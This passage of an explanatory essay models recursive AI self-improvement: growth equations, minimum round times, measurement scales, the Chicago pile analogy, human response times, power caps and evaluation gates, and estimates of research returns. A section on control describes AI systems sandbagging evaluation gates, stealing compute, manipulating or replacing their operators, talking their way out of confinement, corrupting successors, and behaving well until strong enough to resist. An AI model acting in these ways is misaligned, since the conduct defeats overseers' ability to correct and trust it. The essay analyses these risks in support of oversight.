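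However, the mathematical category is a poor guide to which loop would be more powerful on any date that matters, and so to which one to worry about. Starting from A = 1, the first loop, with its enormous gains, goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all within 2.1 times the length of the first round. The second loop, with its tiny gains, has reached about 3 by then. Its singularity arrives at about 100 times the length of the first round, and the loop must complete infinitely many rounds to get there.

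The theorem also shows why doubling time can mislead. If every round takes a month and the gain per round keeps growing, the doubling time shrinks towards zero. That's a sign of runaway growth, but the month-long rounds rule out a singularity. Only the generation time can show whether a singularity is possible.

The same limit appears in continuous models that include a delay. Suppose the speed of improvement depends on the program's power a fixed time T earlier, so that dA/dt = f(A(t − T)). During the first interval of length T, the speed depends only on the program's power before the start, which is finite, so power is still finite at the end of the interval. The same reasoning applies to every later interval.

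In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the computer scientist Mikhail Burtsev (2026) worked out how a delay of this kind limits the speed of growth. His model has a reproduction number, which compares how much an improvement boosts later research with how quickly research is getting harder. When this number is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. However much research effort is added, their growth rate can't exceed the logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the delay. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of six months, the extra progress from an improvement can double at most once every six months.

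### What happens when rounds reach a minimum length

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink to zero. A program can already redesign its scaffold (the code around a model that gives it tools and instructions) in seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI system better, and he expects improvements to it to run out soon if the model stays the same. Designing a better training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making technology could take decades.

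Yudkowsky's doublings illustrate the effect of a minimum time per round. Without a minimum, power reaches infinity after four years, or 208 weeks. Now suppose that every round takes at least a week. The first seven rounds last 104, 52, 26, 13, 6.5, 3.25 and 1.625 weeks, and the next would fall below the limit. After those seven rounds, or about 206 weeks, the program is 128 times as powerful as at the start. Every later round takes one week, so power doubles weekly and growth is exponential.

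The minimum prevents the singularity less than two weeks before it was due, but growth remains very fast. A year of weekly doublings multiplies power by about 4.5 million billion. With a minimum of 13 weeks, the rounds stop shrinking after 195 weeks, when the program is 16 times as powerful as at the start, and its power then grows 16-fold a year. With a minimum of 26 weeks, it grows fourfold a year. Any minimum prevents power from becoming infinite in a finite time, but whether growth is still explosive in the ordinary sense depends on how long the minimum is.

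The percentage gain per round also has to stay the same for this to work. If each round adds a fixed amount instead, growth becomes linear once the rounds stop getting shorter. Ord finds a fixed percentage quite plausible and assumes it in describing how an explosion might proceed.

At first, people do all the research and progress is exponential at a human pace. In the runaway phase that follows, AI takes over more of the work, which shortens the generation time and raises the growth rate. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Finally, power approaches some ceiling and the curve flattens.

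For the last phase, Ord uses the standard equation for limited growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling. When A is small compared with K, the second term has little effect. If K is a million and A has reached a thousand, the growth rate has fallen by only 0.1%. When A gets close to K, the two terms nearly cancel and growth nearly stops. The same kind of correction can be applied to runaway growth.

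Like Sandberg, Ord thinks that a singular equation can still be useful until it breaks down. If the program with p = 1.5 has a ceiling far above 10,000 times its starting power, the equation works almost perfectly until year 1.98, by which time the program's power has grown ten-thousandfold. The equation fails only in the last week or so before the singularity.

### How far the answer depends on the measure

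All of this treats A as if everyone agreed how to measure it. Suppose instead that one researcher uses A and another uses its logarithm, B = ln A. The equation dA/dt = kA^p then becomes

dB/dt = ke^((p−1)B)

When p is 1, the right side is k, so A grows exponentially while B grows linearly, as Chalmers's concession about logarithmic measures implied.

Chess ratings are a real example. On the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8 again. As Ord explains, Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. The straight line in Felten's chess graph therefore also represents exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

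The choice of scale also changes how growth looks in Felten's own equation. On his scale, intelligence grows roughly as T log T, which is almost a straight line. If that scale works like Elo, the same history means that the odds of beating a fixed rival grow roughly as T^T, which is runaway growth, faster than any exponential. This doesn't refute Felten, because he was asking how much a better designer improves the next design. Answering that requires evidence about design, which neither chess scale provides.

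Other changes of scale matter less. A growth exponent of 1.5 becomes 2 if we measure the square root of A instead of A, and 1.25 if we measure A². The exponent stays above 1 in both cases, but its value means little unless we know the scale.

Growth that has a singularity still has one after any of these changes. If a quantity becomes infinite by a certain date, its logarithm does too, because the logarithm grows without limit whenever the quantity does. Ord concludes that whether growth is faster than exponential often depends on the measure, while whether it has a singularity depends on the measure much less.

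Some measures of AI progress can become infinite while others stay finite, and one of the best-known might do this. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Suppose a model has a 10% chance in each hour of work of making a mistake that ruins the task. Its time horizon is then about 7 hours. If engineers reduce the error rate by one percentage point a month, the horizon is 14 hours after five months, 69 hours after nine months and infinite after ten. A graph of the horizon would look like runaway growth towards a singularity, even though the error rate fell steadily to zero.

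This is possible because the model has only become perfectly reliable at a certain kind of task. Ord notes that it might still lack other abilities, such as creativity or learning from a few examples, and that another system might solve much harder problems with far less compute. He compares such cases to a coordinate singularity. The first mathematical description of a black hole had a singularity at its outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates. He also doubts that a longer time horizon would itself drive generation times towards zero, because the horizon measures how long a system can work, not how fast.

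The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, gave an example with the same structure. Perfect chess play scores 1, and a program's intelligence at time t is t, so the program approaches perfection steadily, with no explosion. On the scale 1/(1 − t), the same program's intelligence becomes infinite at t = 1. Hutter thought the original scale made more sense, because a program at 0.501 is only slightly better than one at 0.5. He had also helped develop a formal measure of general intelligence that runs from 0 to 1, on which no agent can become infinitely intelligent. But he allowed that a tiny lead near the top of such a scale might decide who wins.

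### Faster or more intelligent?

Hutter's main distinction was between a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly, and an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence itself rises far beyond the human level. He illustrated it with a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If extra computing power speeds up the minds and their world equally, the inhabitants notice only that events outside seem to slow down. They make the same decisions in the same order. People outside see them think faster and faster and eventually can't follow, but no individual mind has become more intelligent.

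If only the minds speed up, they have more time to think about each observation, and their decisions should improve. But they also receive less information per hour of thought, so Hutter suspected there was a limit to how much the extra time could help. If the extra computing power goes into more minds instead of faster ones, the society may produce inventions more quickly. He was unsure whether it would also become more intelligent as a whole. Ant colonies seem cleverer than single ants, but larger committees don't reliably make better decisions.

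In many recent models, A stands for computational efficiency rather than intelligence, so when A doubles, the same hardware can do twice as much AI research. Ord calls the resulting runaway growth a "labour explosion". He thinks it may set a lower limit on what is possible, since the systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, but he says nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion.

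Hutter thought an intelligence explosion was implausible with fixed computing resources, even if the algorithms improved. He gave little argument for this, but the efficiency models don't directly contradict it, because an explosion in the research that fixed hardware can do might not raise intelligence much. He did think intelligence was more than speed, since people are more intelligent than dogs for reasons other than thinking faster, and he saw no good reason to put humans near the top of the possible range.

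### Why measuring p today can't settle the outcome

One difficulty in predicting future growth from current AI development is measuring p precisely enough. Each time power doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(p−1), so it rises by about 7% if p = 1.1 and falls by about 7% if p = 0.9. To tell these cases apart after a single doubling, researchers would have to measure growth rates to within a few percent, on a scale whose meaning they may disagree about.

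Even perfect measurements could not establish whether growth will run away, because the blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity and measurements cover only the levels that programs have already reached. Suppose p is exactly 1.5 until power has risen a thousandfold, which takes about 1.94 years in the earlier example, and exactly 1 from then on. Anyone who measured p during that rise would predict a singularity at year 2, but it would never come, because power would from then on double every eight days. A discovery that made research easier could equally well raise p above 1 after a long period below it.

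A growth rate can also rise in every period without producing a singularity. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continues, the measure rises about 310-fold in a year, but it stays finite on every date.

The human population's growth rate has changed over its long history. Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. In a comment under his first post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that population growth had once been 0.001% a year, then 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues described this history with a curve that became infinite in 2026. Time reported that the most likely date was Friday 13 November, though von Foerster did not literally expect an infinite population. That date has passed, and the population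 is a little over eight billion.

The physicist Victor Yakovenko re-examined the claim in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that population grew exponentially at first, then gradually faster, and from about 1700 followed a hyperbola with a singularity around 2030. The growth exponent p therefore rose from 1 to 2. Since the 1960s the percentage growth rate has more than halved while population has kept rising, which puts p below 1. A prediction made in 1950 from the measured value of p would soon have failed, despite being based on centuries of good data.

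Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion from his model. Fast progress can come from plenty of money, people and compute without any self-amplification, while a process that has just become self-amplifying may look like ordinary progress for some time. A runaway phase can also be short and still have a lasting effect. In one of his illustrative scenarios, the reproduction number rises slightly above 1 and falls back below it before AI reaches his threshold for general human-level ability. AI still reaches that threshold after 12.9 years, compared with 24 years without any feedback. He chose the strength of the feedback to show different kinds of behaviour, so these figures are not forecasts.

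Ord would still count a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He also wants to know whether the exponent is rising or falling, and how far and how quickly generation times can shrink. The size of the gains is not a substitute for this information. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, notes that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that follows.

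## When does a self-improving system become uncontrollable?

A government that knew a company's generation times could compare them with its own reaction time to help judge whether people can stay in control. But "uncontrollable" can mean several things. It can mean that growth has no bound in the model, or that growth outruns the response time, τ, which is how long people need to notice a problem, decide what to do and make a brake take effect. It can also mean that overseers can no longer judge the system's work, so they don't know whether anything needs correcting, or that the system resists correction, for instance by deceiving or locking out the people who attempt it.

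Each of these can happen without the others. The program with p = 1.5 and k = 0.01 has unbounded growth, but its singularity is 200 years away, so a government that took several years to act could still stop it at almost any time in the first century. A program that levels off at a thousand times its starting power has bounded growth, but if it gets there in a week, it will probably finish before anyone responds. Strong chess programs play moves that their owners can't evaluate without another chess program, but the owners can still switch them off. A computer worm never becomes more intelligent, but it can be very hard to remove from a network.

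The growth models apply directly only to unbounded growth and speed. Their equations describe a system's power over time, which is easy to compare with τ. They don't include how well people can judge a piece of work or what the system is trying to achieve. More power presumably makes both problems worse, but we can't work out from the equations how much power it takes.

### The Chicago pile

People can control a nuclear reactor even though its reaction sustains itself. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi and his team built at the University of Chicago. The reaction depended on the pile's multiplication factor, k, the average number of new neutrons that result from one neutron. (This k is unrelated to the pace k in the growth equations.) Adding bricks raised k because a neutron then had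 more chances to hit a uranium atom before it left the pile.

Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, so as the team added layer 57, they inserted rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. On 2 December 1942 they pulled one rod out six inches at a time. After each step the neutron level rose and then settled, as it does in Turing's subcritical pile. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the level would not settle. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later, enough time for 14 doublings, or about a 16,000-fold increase.

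At that point k was 1.0006. The growth was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed. Fragments of the split atoms release these anywhere from a fraction of a second to a minute or more after the split. The rest were prompt neutrons, which come out almost instantly. The prompt neutrons alone gave a k of 0.9946, so the reaction would have died away without the delayed ones. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

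The difference follows from the formula for doubling time, D = T × ln 2 / ln m. With m = 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations. A generation of prompt neutrons lasts roughly a ten-thousandth of a second, so 1,155 of them take about a tenth of a second. The delayed neutrons are few, but they arrive so late that they make the average generation about a thousand times longer.

The pile therefore had two thresholds. It became self-sustaining at k = 1, but prompt neutrons alone could sustain the reaction only above about k = 1.006. Fermi's team went about a tenth of the way from the lower threshold to the higher one. At the actual rate, the neutron level would have risen by 19% if someone had taken thirty seconds to push the rod back in. If it had doubled every tenth of a second, it would have had time to double 300 times in those thirty seconds, and the pile would have destroyed itself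 long before then. The distance between the thresholds depends on the fuel. In plutonium only about 0.2% of the neutrons are delayed, so the safe range is about a third as wide.

Yudkowsky calls an AI system "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains quickly, for example by rewriting its software or getting access to more servers, without waiting for new chip factories. In the pile, delayed neutrons set the pace only because prompt neutrons could not keep the reaction going alone. Similarly, the years it takes to build a chip factory limit the speed of self-improvement only while software improvements can't sustain it by themselves.

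He added in a footnote that "No argument by analogy is intended", and he named two ways AI differs from the pile. One is that Fermi understood neutrons well enough to predict when the level would keep climbing, while nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system's ability grows as it improves itself. If Fermi had simply expected the graph to go on behaving as before, or had kept adding bricks to see what happened, the result could have been disastrous.

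The other difference is that a capable agent with a goal looks for ways around whatever is blocking it, whereas uranium bricks can't push the cadmium rod back out or rearrange themselves so that it absorbs fewer neutrons. Yudkowsky noted that, depending on its goals, a system might steal poorly defended computing power. The pile is therefore a good illustration of how quickly control can be lost, but not of how a system might resist control.

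### How much can change during the response time?

If a system's power doubles every D, it grows by a factor of 2^(τ/D) in the time τ that people take to respond. The figures in this table are illustrative, not a forecast.

| Doubling time | Response takes 1 week | 1 month | 3 months | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 2 | 8 | about 4,100 |
| 1 week | 2 | 20 | about 8,000 | about 4.5 million billion |

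The control threshold also depends on how much the system can grow before a plan for stopping it no longer works. Suppose a plan works as long as the system is no more than F times as powerful as it was when people started to respond. The plan fails if the response time τ is longer than D × log₂ F, where D is the time the system's power takes to double. For F = 10, people have about 3.3 months if power doubles monthly and 3.3 weeks if it doubles weekly. Nobody has measured F, and it probably varies a lot between plans. Cutting the electricity to a building might still stop a program that has become a thousand times as efficient, while a filter trained on the old version's mistakes might fail much sooner.

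The response time is the sum of several delays. Suppose a company tests its system every six weeks, takes two weeks to analyse the results, four weeks to agree on a response and one week to carry it out. A problem that appears just after a test will last thirteen weeks. If the company tests every three weeks instead, the total falls to ten weeks. With weekly doublings, growth over the response time falls from about 8,000-fold to about 1,000-fold.

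An exponentially growing problem can go unnoticed for most of the time available to deal with it. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of bacteria that double every hour. The colony takes a day or two to become visible, and then only a few hours to cover the dish.

In runaway growth, the doubling time also gets shorter while people respond. The program with dA/dt = A^1.5, where A starts at 1 and time is in years, reaches its singularity after two years, and the time left at any point is 2/√A years. This falls below three months when A passes 64, a year and nine months after the start. The next table shows how much the program grows in the three months after people begin to respond.

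| Power when the response begins | Growth over the next three months |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3-fold |
| 4 | 1.8-fold |
| 16 | 4-fold |
| 32 | 12-fold |
| 50 | 74-fold |
| 60 | about 990-fold |
| 64 | no limit |

The program takes three months to grow from 16 to 64. In the model, people who begin to respond at 16 therefore face a fourfold increase, while those who begin three months later, at 64, face unlimited growth.

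The figure of 64 applies only to this equation. With p = 1.1 and the same starting speed, the singularity is less than three months away only once power has passed about 10¹⁶. But power already doubles more than once a month after it passes about a billion. So even in a model with a singularity, people may be unable to keep up long before it is close.

Because improvements come in rounds, people could require reviewers to approve each new version before it works on its successor. The review would then be part of the generation time, and the system couldn't get several generations ahead of the reviewers. Ord's list of possible restrictions on self-improvement includes enforced pauses at set levels of capability and limits on how much capability may rise per month. A limit of 20% a month, for example, would allow at most a 1.7-fold increase during a three-month response.

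The size of each round matters too. If power quadruples every two months instead of doubling every month, people see only half as many versions. Ord worries that bigger jumps between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

People can also fall behind when growth isn't accelerating. In Ord's example of AI that makes research ten times as fast, every doubling time becomes a tenth as long. If power used to double every ten months, it would rise by 23% in the three months people took to respond. After the speed-up, it would rise eightfold in the same three months.

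*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates a tenfold speed-up by imagining the history of the twentieth century at that pace. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

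New technology doesn't speed up human thought, and many institutions keep fixed schedules. If technology advanced ten times as fast, people would have a tenth of the time to respond to each change, as if the rate of change were ordinary but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could shorten the response time, perhaps by a lot, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that the speed of human brains and the pace of institutions would still limit good decision-making.

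This concern doesn't depend on expecting an intelligence explosion. Ord said in an interview with Wiblin (2026) that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't cause one.

### Can caps and gates guarantee control?

An automatic brake could act within seconds. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari try to prove that brakes such as power caps and evaluation gates can prevent runaway growth. (An evaluation gate stops development until the system passes a test.) With A for capability, their main inequality is

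dA/dt ≤ Φ(A) × φ(t)

Here φ is the rate at which the hardware can process information. It is limited by whichever is scarcest of usable electrical power, memory bandwidth, and the bandwidth for moving data in and out. Erasing a bit takes a physical minimum of energy, so a data centre with a fixed power supply can erase only a limited number of bits per second. Φ(A) represents how much more improvement a more capable system gets from the same amount of processing.

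Dividing both sides by Φ(A) and integrating gives

∫ dA/Φ(A) ≤ ∫ φ(t) dt

where the left side runs from the starting capability to the current one and the right side from the start to the current date. If the hardware is limited, the right side is finite on every date. If the left side would have to be infinite for A to become infinite, then A can't become infinite by any fixed date.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on the condition on Φ. Suppose the cap keeps φ at 1, Φ(A) = A², and growth is as fast as the inequality allows. A system that starts at A = 1 then reaches infinite capability after one year while using no more electricity than on the first day. The cap prevents a singularity only if the benefit from each unit of processing rises roughly in proportion to capability, or more slowly, so applying it still requires answering much the same question about returns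 that it was supposed to make unnecessary.

Ruling out a singularity also isn't enough to keep people in control. Exponential growth at any rate satisfies the condition, so a system whose power doubles every week would pass, even though it would grow about 8,000-fold in three months. Jafari and colleagues say their policies "provably preclude uncontrolled growth", but their proof excludes only growth to infinity by a fixed date. They also claim, in their stabilisation theorem, that capability stays bounded if the permitted speed of improvement has a finite maximum. This doesn't follow, because a system that gains only one unit a year will eventually pass every level.

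They also propose using the growth exponent p as a warning sign, which operators could calculate from their records as the slope of the logarithm of improvement speed against the logarithm of capability. A value clearly above 1 would be evidence of runaway growth. They assert that p stays the same under any strictly increasing rescaling of the error scores used to calculate capability. With a single benchmark, such a rescaling could turn a capability score of A into ln A, so comparing p on those two scales directly tests the claim.

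Exponential growth in A is linear growth in B = ln A, so the exponent is 1 on the A scale and 0 on the B scale. The difference is more worrying when growth is runaway. If dA/dt = A^1.5, then dB/dt = e^(B/2), and the exponent on the B scale is B/2. This starts at 0 and passes 1 only when A reaches about 7.4, which happens after fifteen months, nine months before the singularity. Until then, an operator using the logarithmic scale would see no warning, while one using the original scale would have measured 1.5 from the first day.

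Even adding a constant to the scale changes the exponent. If dA/dt = A and the operator reports A + 1 instead of A, the measured exponent at A = 1 is 2 rather than 1, although the difference shrinks as A grows. If A has a singularity, meaning it becomes infinite in finite time, then ln A has one too, but a slope measured over a few months can't establish whether there will be one.

A further problem with the scale that Jafari and colleagues recommend is that capability can never become infinite on it. The scale measures, in logarithmic units, how far a system's errors have fallen towards a fixed minimum for each task. If errors start at twice the minimum on every task, for example, the score can rise by at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

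The guarantees also assume that somebody enforces the caps. The stabilisation theorem assumes that a suitable policy exists and is in force, but Jafari and colleagues omit the detailed design of the controls and leave deliberate violations to future work. In practice, a power cap would have to cover all the hardware the system could use, including any that it rented or stole. The gate relies on benchmark scores, so a system that deliberately scored badly might pass. The operators would have to be willing to slow down while their competitors carried on, and they would have to keep the software that controls the brakes out of the system's reach.

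Caps could still be useful, because slower growth gives people more time. If a cap halves the speed of the program with p = 1.5, the singularity comes after four years instead of two, and only three months remain once A reaches 256 instead of 64.

### When overseers can't judge the work

People who can slow or stop a self-improving system still need to know when to do so, and testing a system properly can take a long time. Suppose a new chess program wins 50.5% of its games against the old version, with no draws. Its makers would need about 27,000 games to be 95% confident that it was better at all. Rare faults are also hard to find. If a program fails on average once in every 10,000 uses, 10,000 tests have a 37% chance of missing the fault.

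Improvement at chess is relatively easy to measure, because a computer can play 27,000 games in a few days and the rules determine who won. Judging a new training method or a large piece of software is harder, because overseers first have to decide what counts as an improvement. More thorough testing also delays their response, so they may have to choose between understanding a system well and acting quickly.

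Whether people can judge a system's work depends on how capable it is compared with them, not directly on how fast it improved. Suppose reviewers can check a system's work reliably until it is a hundred times as capable as it is today. The system reaches that limit in 6.6 months if its capability doubles every month, or in 6.6 years if it doubles every year. Slower growth postpones the problem but solves it only if the reviewers get better in the meantime.

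People might be able to oversee a system more capable than they are, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, a computer can verify every line of a formal proof that no person could have discovered. A trusted AI system could also help check a more powerful one. But researchers who test current models report that some methods of oversight, such as reading a model's written reasoning, are becoming less reliable.

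### When the system resists correction

Good began his 1965 paper by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. His passage on the intelligence explosion ends with the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, notes that people who quote Good nearly always leave out both statements. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, for example, ends its quotation just before the condition.

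Barrat takes the condition to mean that Good didn't expect people to know how to control such a machine, and that the machine would have to tell them. But people who can't work out how to control the machine will also have trouble checking its advice, so they need it to be honest and cooperative before they have any reliable way to make it so.

Docility also has to carry over from each self-improving system to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation has a 99% chance of remaining docile if the one before it was. If each generation is 10% more powerful than the last, a hundredfold increase in power takes 49 generations. The chance that docility lasts through all 49 is about 61%.

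People might be able to repair a failure if they caught it early. But Ord warns that a single system with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Some of those successors might be better at hiding the fault.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes a 1970 passage in which Good discussed the suggestion that people keep a hand on the power switch. He argued that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, later have them imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people should watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians. The machine wouldn't need to improve itself to do any of this, and the process could take years.

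A system could also resist human control without improving, if it already thinks much faster than people. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that physical confinement wouldn't work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited contact with masters who thought a million times more slowly. For every minute the masters spent thinking, the readers would have nearly two years to come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. Both sides may be thinking at a constant speed, so the danger wouldn't show up in a model of growth.

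A self-improving system becomes uncontrollable only if it improves faster than people can respond or protects its goals from them. Some accounts instead treat the start of self-improvement as the point of no return, after which they say the system develops too rapidly for its creators to change its goals. That could be true of a particular AI system, but by the same reasoning, people would have lost control of the Chicago pile as soon as k passed 1. A program that gets 10% better each year and lets its makers retrain it remains under control. A system might also resist retraining without playing any part in its own development.

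In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares consider it fairly likely that an AI system will improve itself to superintelligence with unprecedented speed, but they don't think their argument that AI would cause human extinction depends on this. It requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. They think the speed of this process matters little to the outcome and mainly affects how soon people have to act.

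They also argue that nobody knows how close the important thresholds are. Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains and are three or four times as large. They grew gradually as humans evolved, yet only humans can go to the moon. A modest change to AI systems might have a similarly large effect, or such an effect might take a decade of new science. Waiting until AI is slightly better than people at everything could therefore leave very little time to act. This is a reason to agree on thresholds for action in advance, as some AI companies have tried to do.

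Their argument is convincing against the view that slow growth is safe in itself. The claim that speed hardly affects the outcome is more doubtful. Slower growth gives people more generations of AI to study and more chances to learn from failures that aren't catastrophic. How much this helps depends on whether weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. If a system behaves well only until it is powerful enough to resist, its years of good behaviour could make people trust it more without making it any safer.

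## Are the returns to AI research high enough for runaway growth?

How quickly people would have to react depends partly on whether the growth exponent p is above 1, meaning that each improvement in AI software makes the next one come sooner. Companies can't measure p directly from their own progress, because people still do much of the research. Economists have therefore used a model of human research to predict what would happen if AI systems did all the work.

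### A model of research

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain how research raises productivity. In the version for AI, A is usually the efficiency of software, meaning how much work it gets out of the same hardware, and L is the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The constant δ scales the rate of progress, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.74 if λ is 0.8. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives a growth rate of δ L^λ A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays the same, this rate falls by a factor of 2^β every time A doubles. Human researchers can therefore sustain exponential growth only if their numbers keep rising.

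Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed amount of compute, C. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. The equation becomes

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth exponent is p = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of A now changes the growth rate in two ways. The larger workforce multiplies it by 2^λ, and the harder ideas divide it by 2^β, so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β.

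The returns to research, r, are the ratio λ/β. Replacing λ with rβ gives

p = 1 + β(r − 1)

Since β is positive, p is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord writes r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is p here. The threshold is 1 under both definitions of r, but other values differ.

Suppose that λ is 0.8, β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months. Then r is 1.6 and p is 1.3, so each doubling takes 81% as long as the one before. Efficiency rises a thousandfold in 28 months and becomes infinite after 32. If β is 1 instead, r and p are both 0.8, so each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before and a thousandfold rise takes ten years.

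Past growth in a research field gives an estimate of r. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate while the number of researchers rose, the rise in L^λ must have exactly offset the rise in A^β. If labour grew at rate g_L and efficiency at rate g_A, then λg_L = βg_A, so r = g_A/g_L. For example, if efficiency doubles every six months and research effort doubles every nine, r is 1.5. This matches the usual definition of r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, because the cumulative total of an exponentially growing effort doubles as often as the effort itself.

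### Eth and Davidson's estimate

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this method to AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their toy model works like Yudkowsky's series of doublings once research gets harder. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before. The work triples each time in one example and rises by half in the other, which correspond to r values of about 0.63 and 1.7.

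To find the real value, Eth and Davidson first collected measurements of software progress. The compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. Rougher studies over shorter periods gave doubling times of 4 to 6 months for translation, 4 months for the board game Go and 25 days for the video game Dota. For language models, the research group Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running efficiency.

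They measured research effort by the number of researchers in a field. Epoch had already used such counts to estimate r for several kinds of software:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability | 3.5 |

A broader comparison of algorithms put the returns at about 4. Eth and Davidson relied most on image recognition, where the estimate was 0.8 to 2.4 (5th to 95th percentile). These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, since chess engines and image classifiers are very different from the systems that might automate AI research.

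The estimates also leave out much of what makes newer AI systems better, because they measure efficiency at fixed tasks. Techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompting and access to tools also let a model do new things, and a single technique often helps as much, in a particular area, as training with five times the compute. Eth and Davidson counted a gain in capability as a doubling of software if it raised AI's research output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. After adjusting for such gains, they put r at about 1 to 4. They then cut this to about 0.5 to 2, because hardware grew throughout the period the data cover and their scenario holds it fixed. The threshold of 1 is in the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

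The formula could also be wrong. Eth and Davidson defended it by arguing that researchers find the easier ideas first and that a typical idea improves software by a percentage. Other technologies show a similar pattern. The cost of solar panels, for example, has fallen by a fairly steady percentage each time cumulative production doubled. But they called most of this evidence speculative or indirect, and said the formula was one of the likelier places for a mistake that would overturn their analysis.

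Other reports from the same year add little independent confirmation, because all of the reports rely heavily on estimates that Epoch's researchers made in 2024. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, concluded that the returns to software research might be high enough for runaway growth but that the evidence wasn't conclusive. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, used r to simulate the speed of an explosion.

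### Estimates for language models

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced new estimates of r for Epoch in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They compared the number of papers published each year on language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning with estimates of software progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports their central estimates, which run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.2, so its lower end is just above the threshold of 1. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning both include values below 1.

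Taken at face value, these estimates are better evidence for runaway growth than the older figures. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r and p are both about 1.39. Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before.

But a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though λ is supposed to account for the effort that large groups waste. The method probably attributes to researchers some progress that came from something else that was growing, such as compute. The data may also be too weak to separate λ from β. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, β would be 0.72 and each doubling would take 82% as long as the last. So even an accurate r wouldn't be enough to determine how sharply progress speeds up.

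A count of language papers also leaves out relevant work from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think errors like this could bias r in either direction. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

### Human researchers and growing compute

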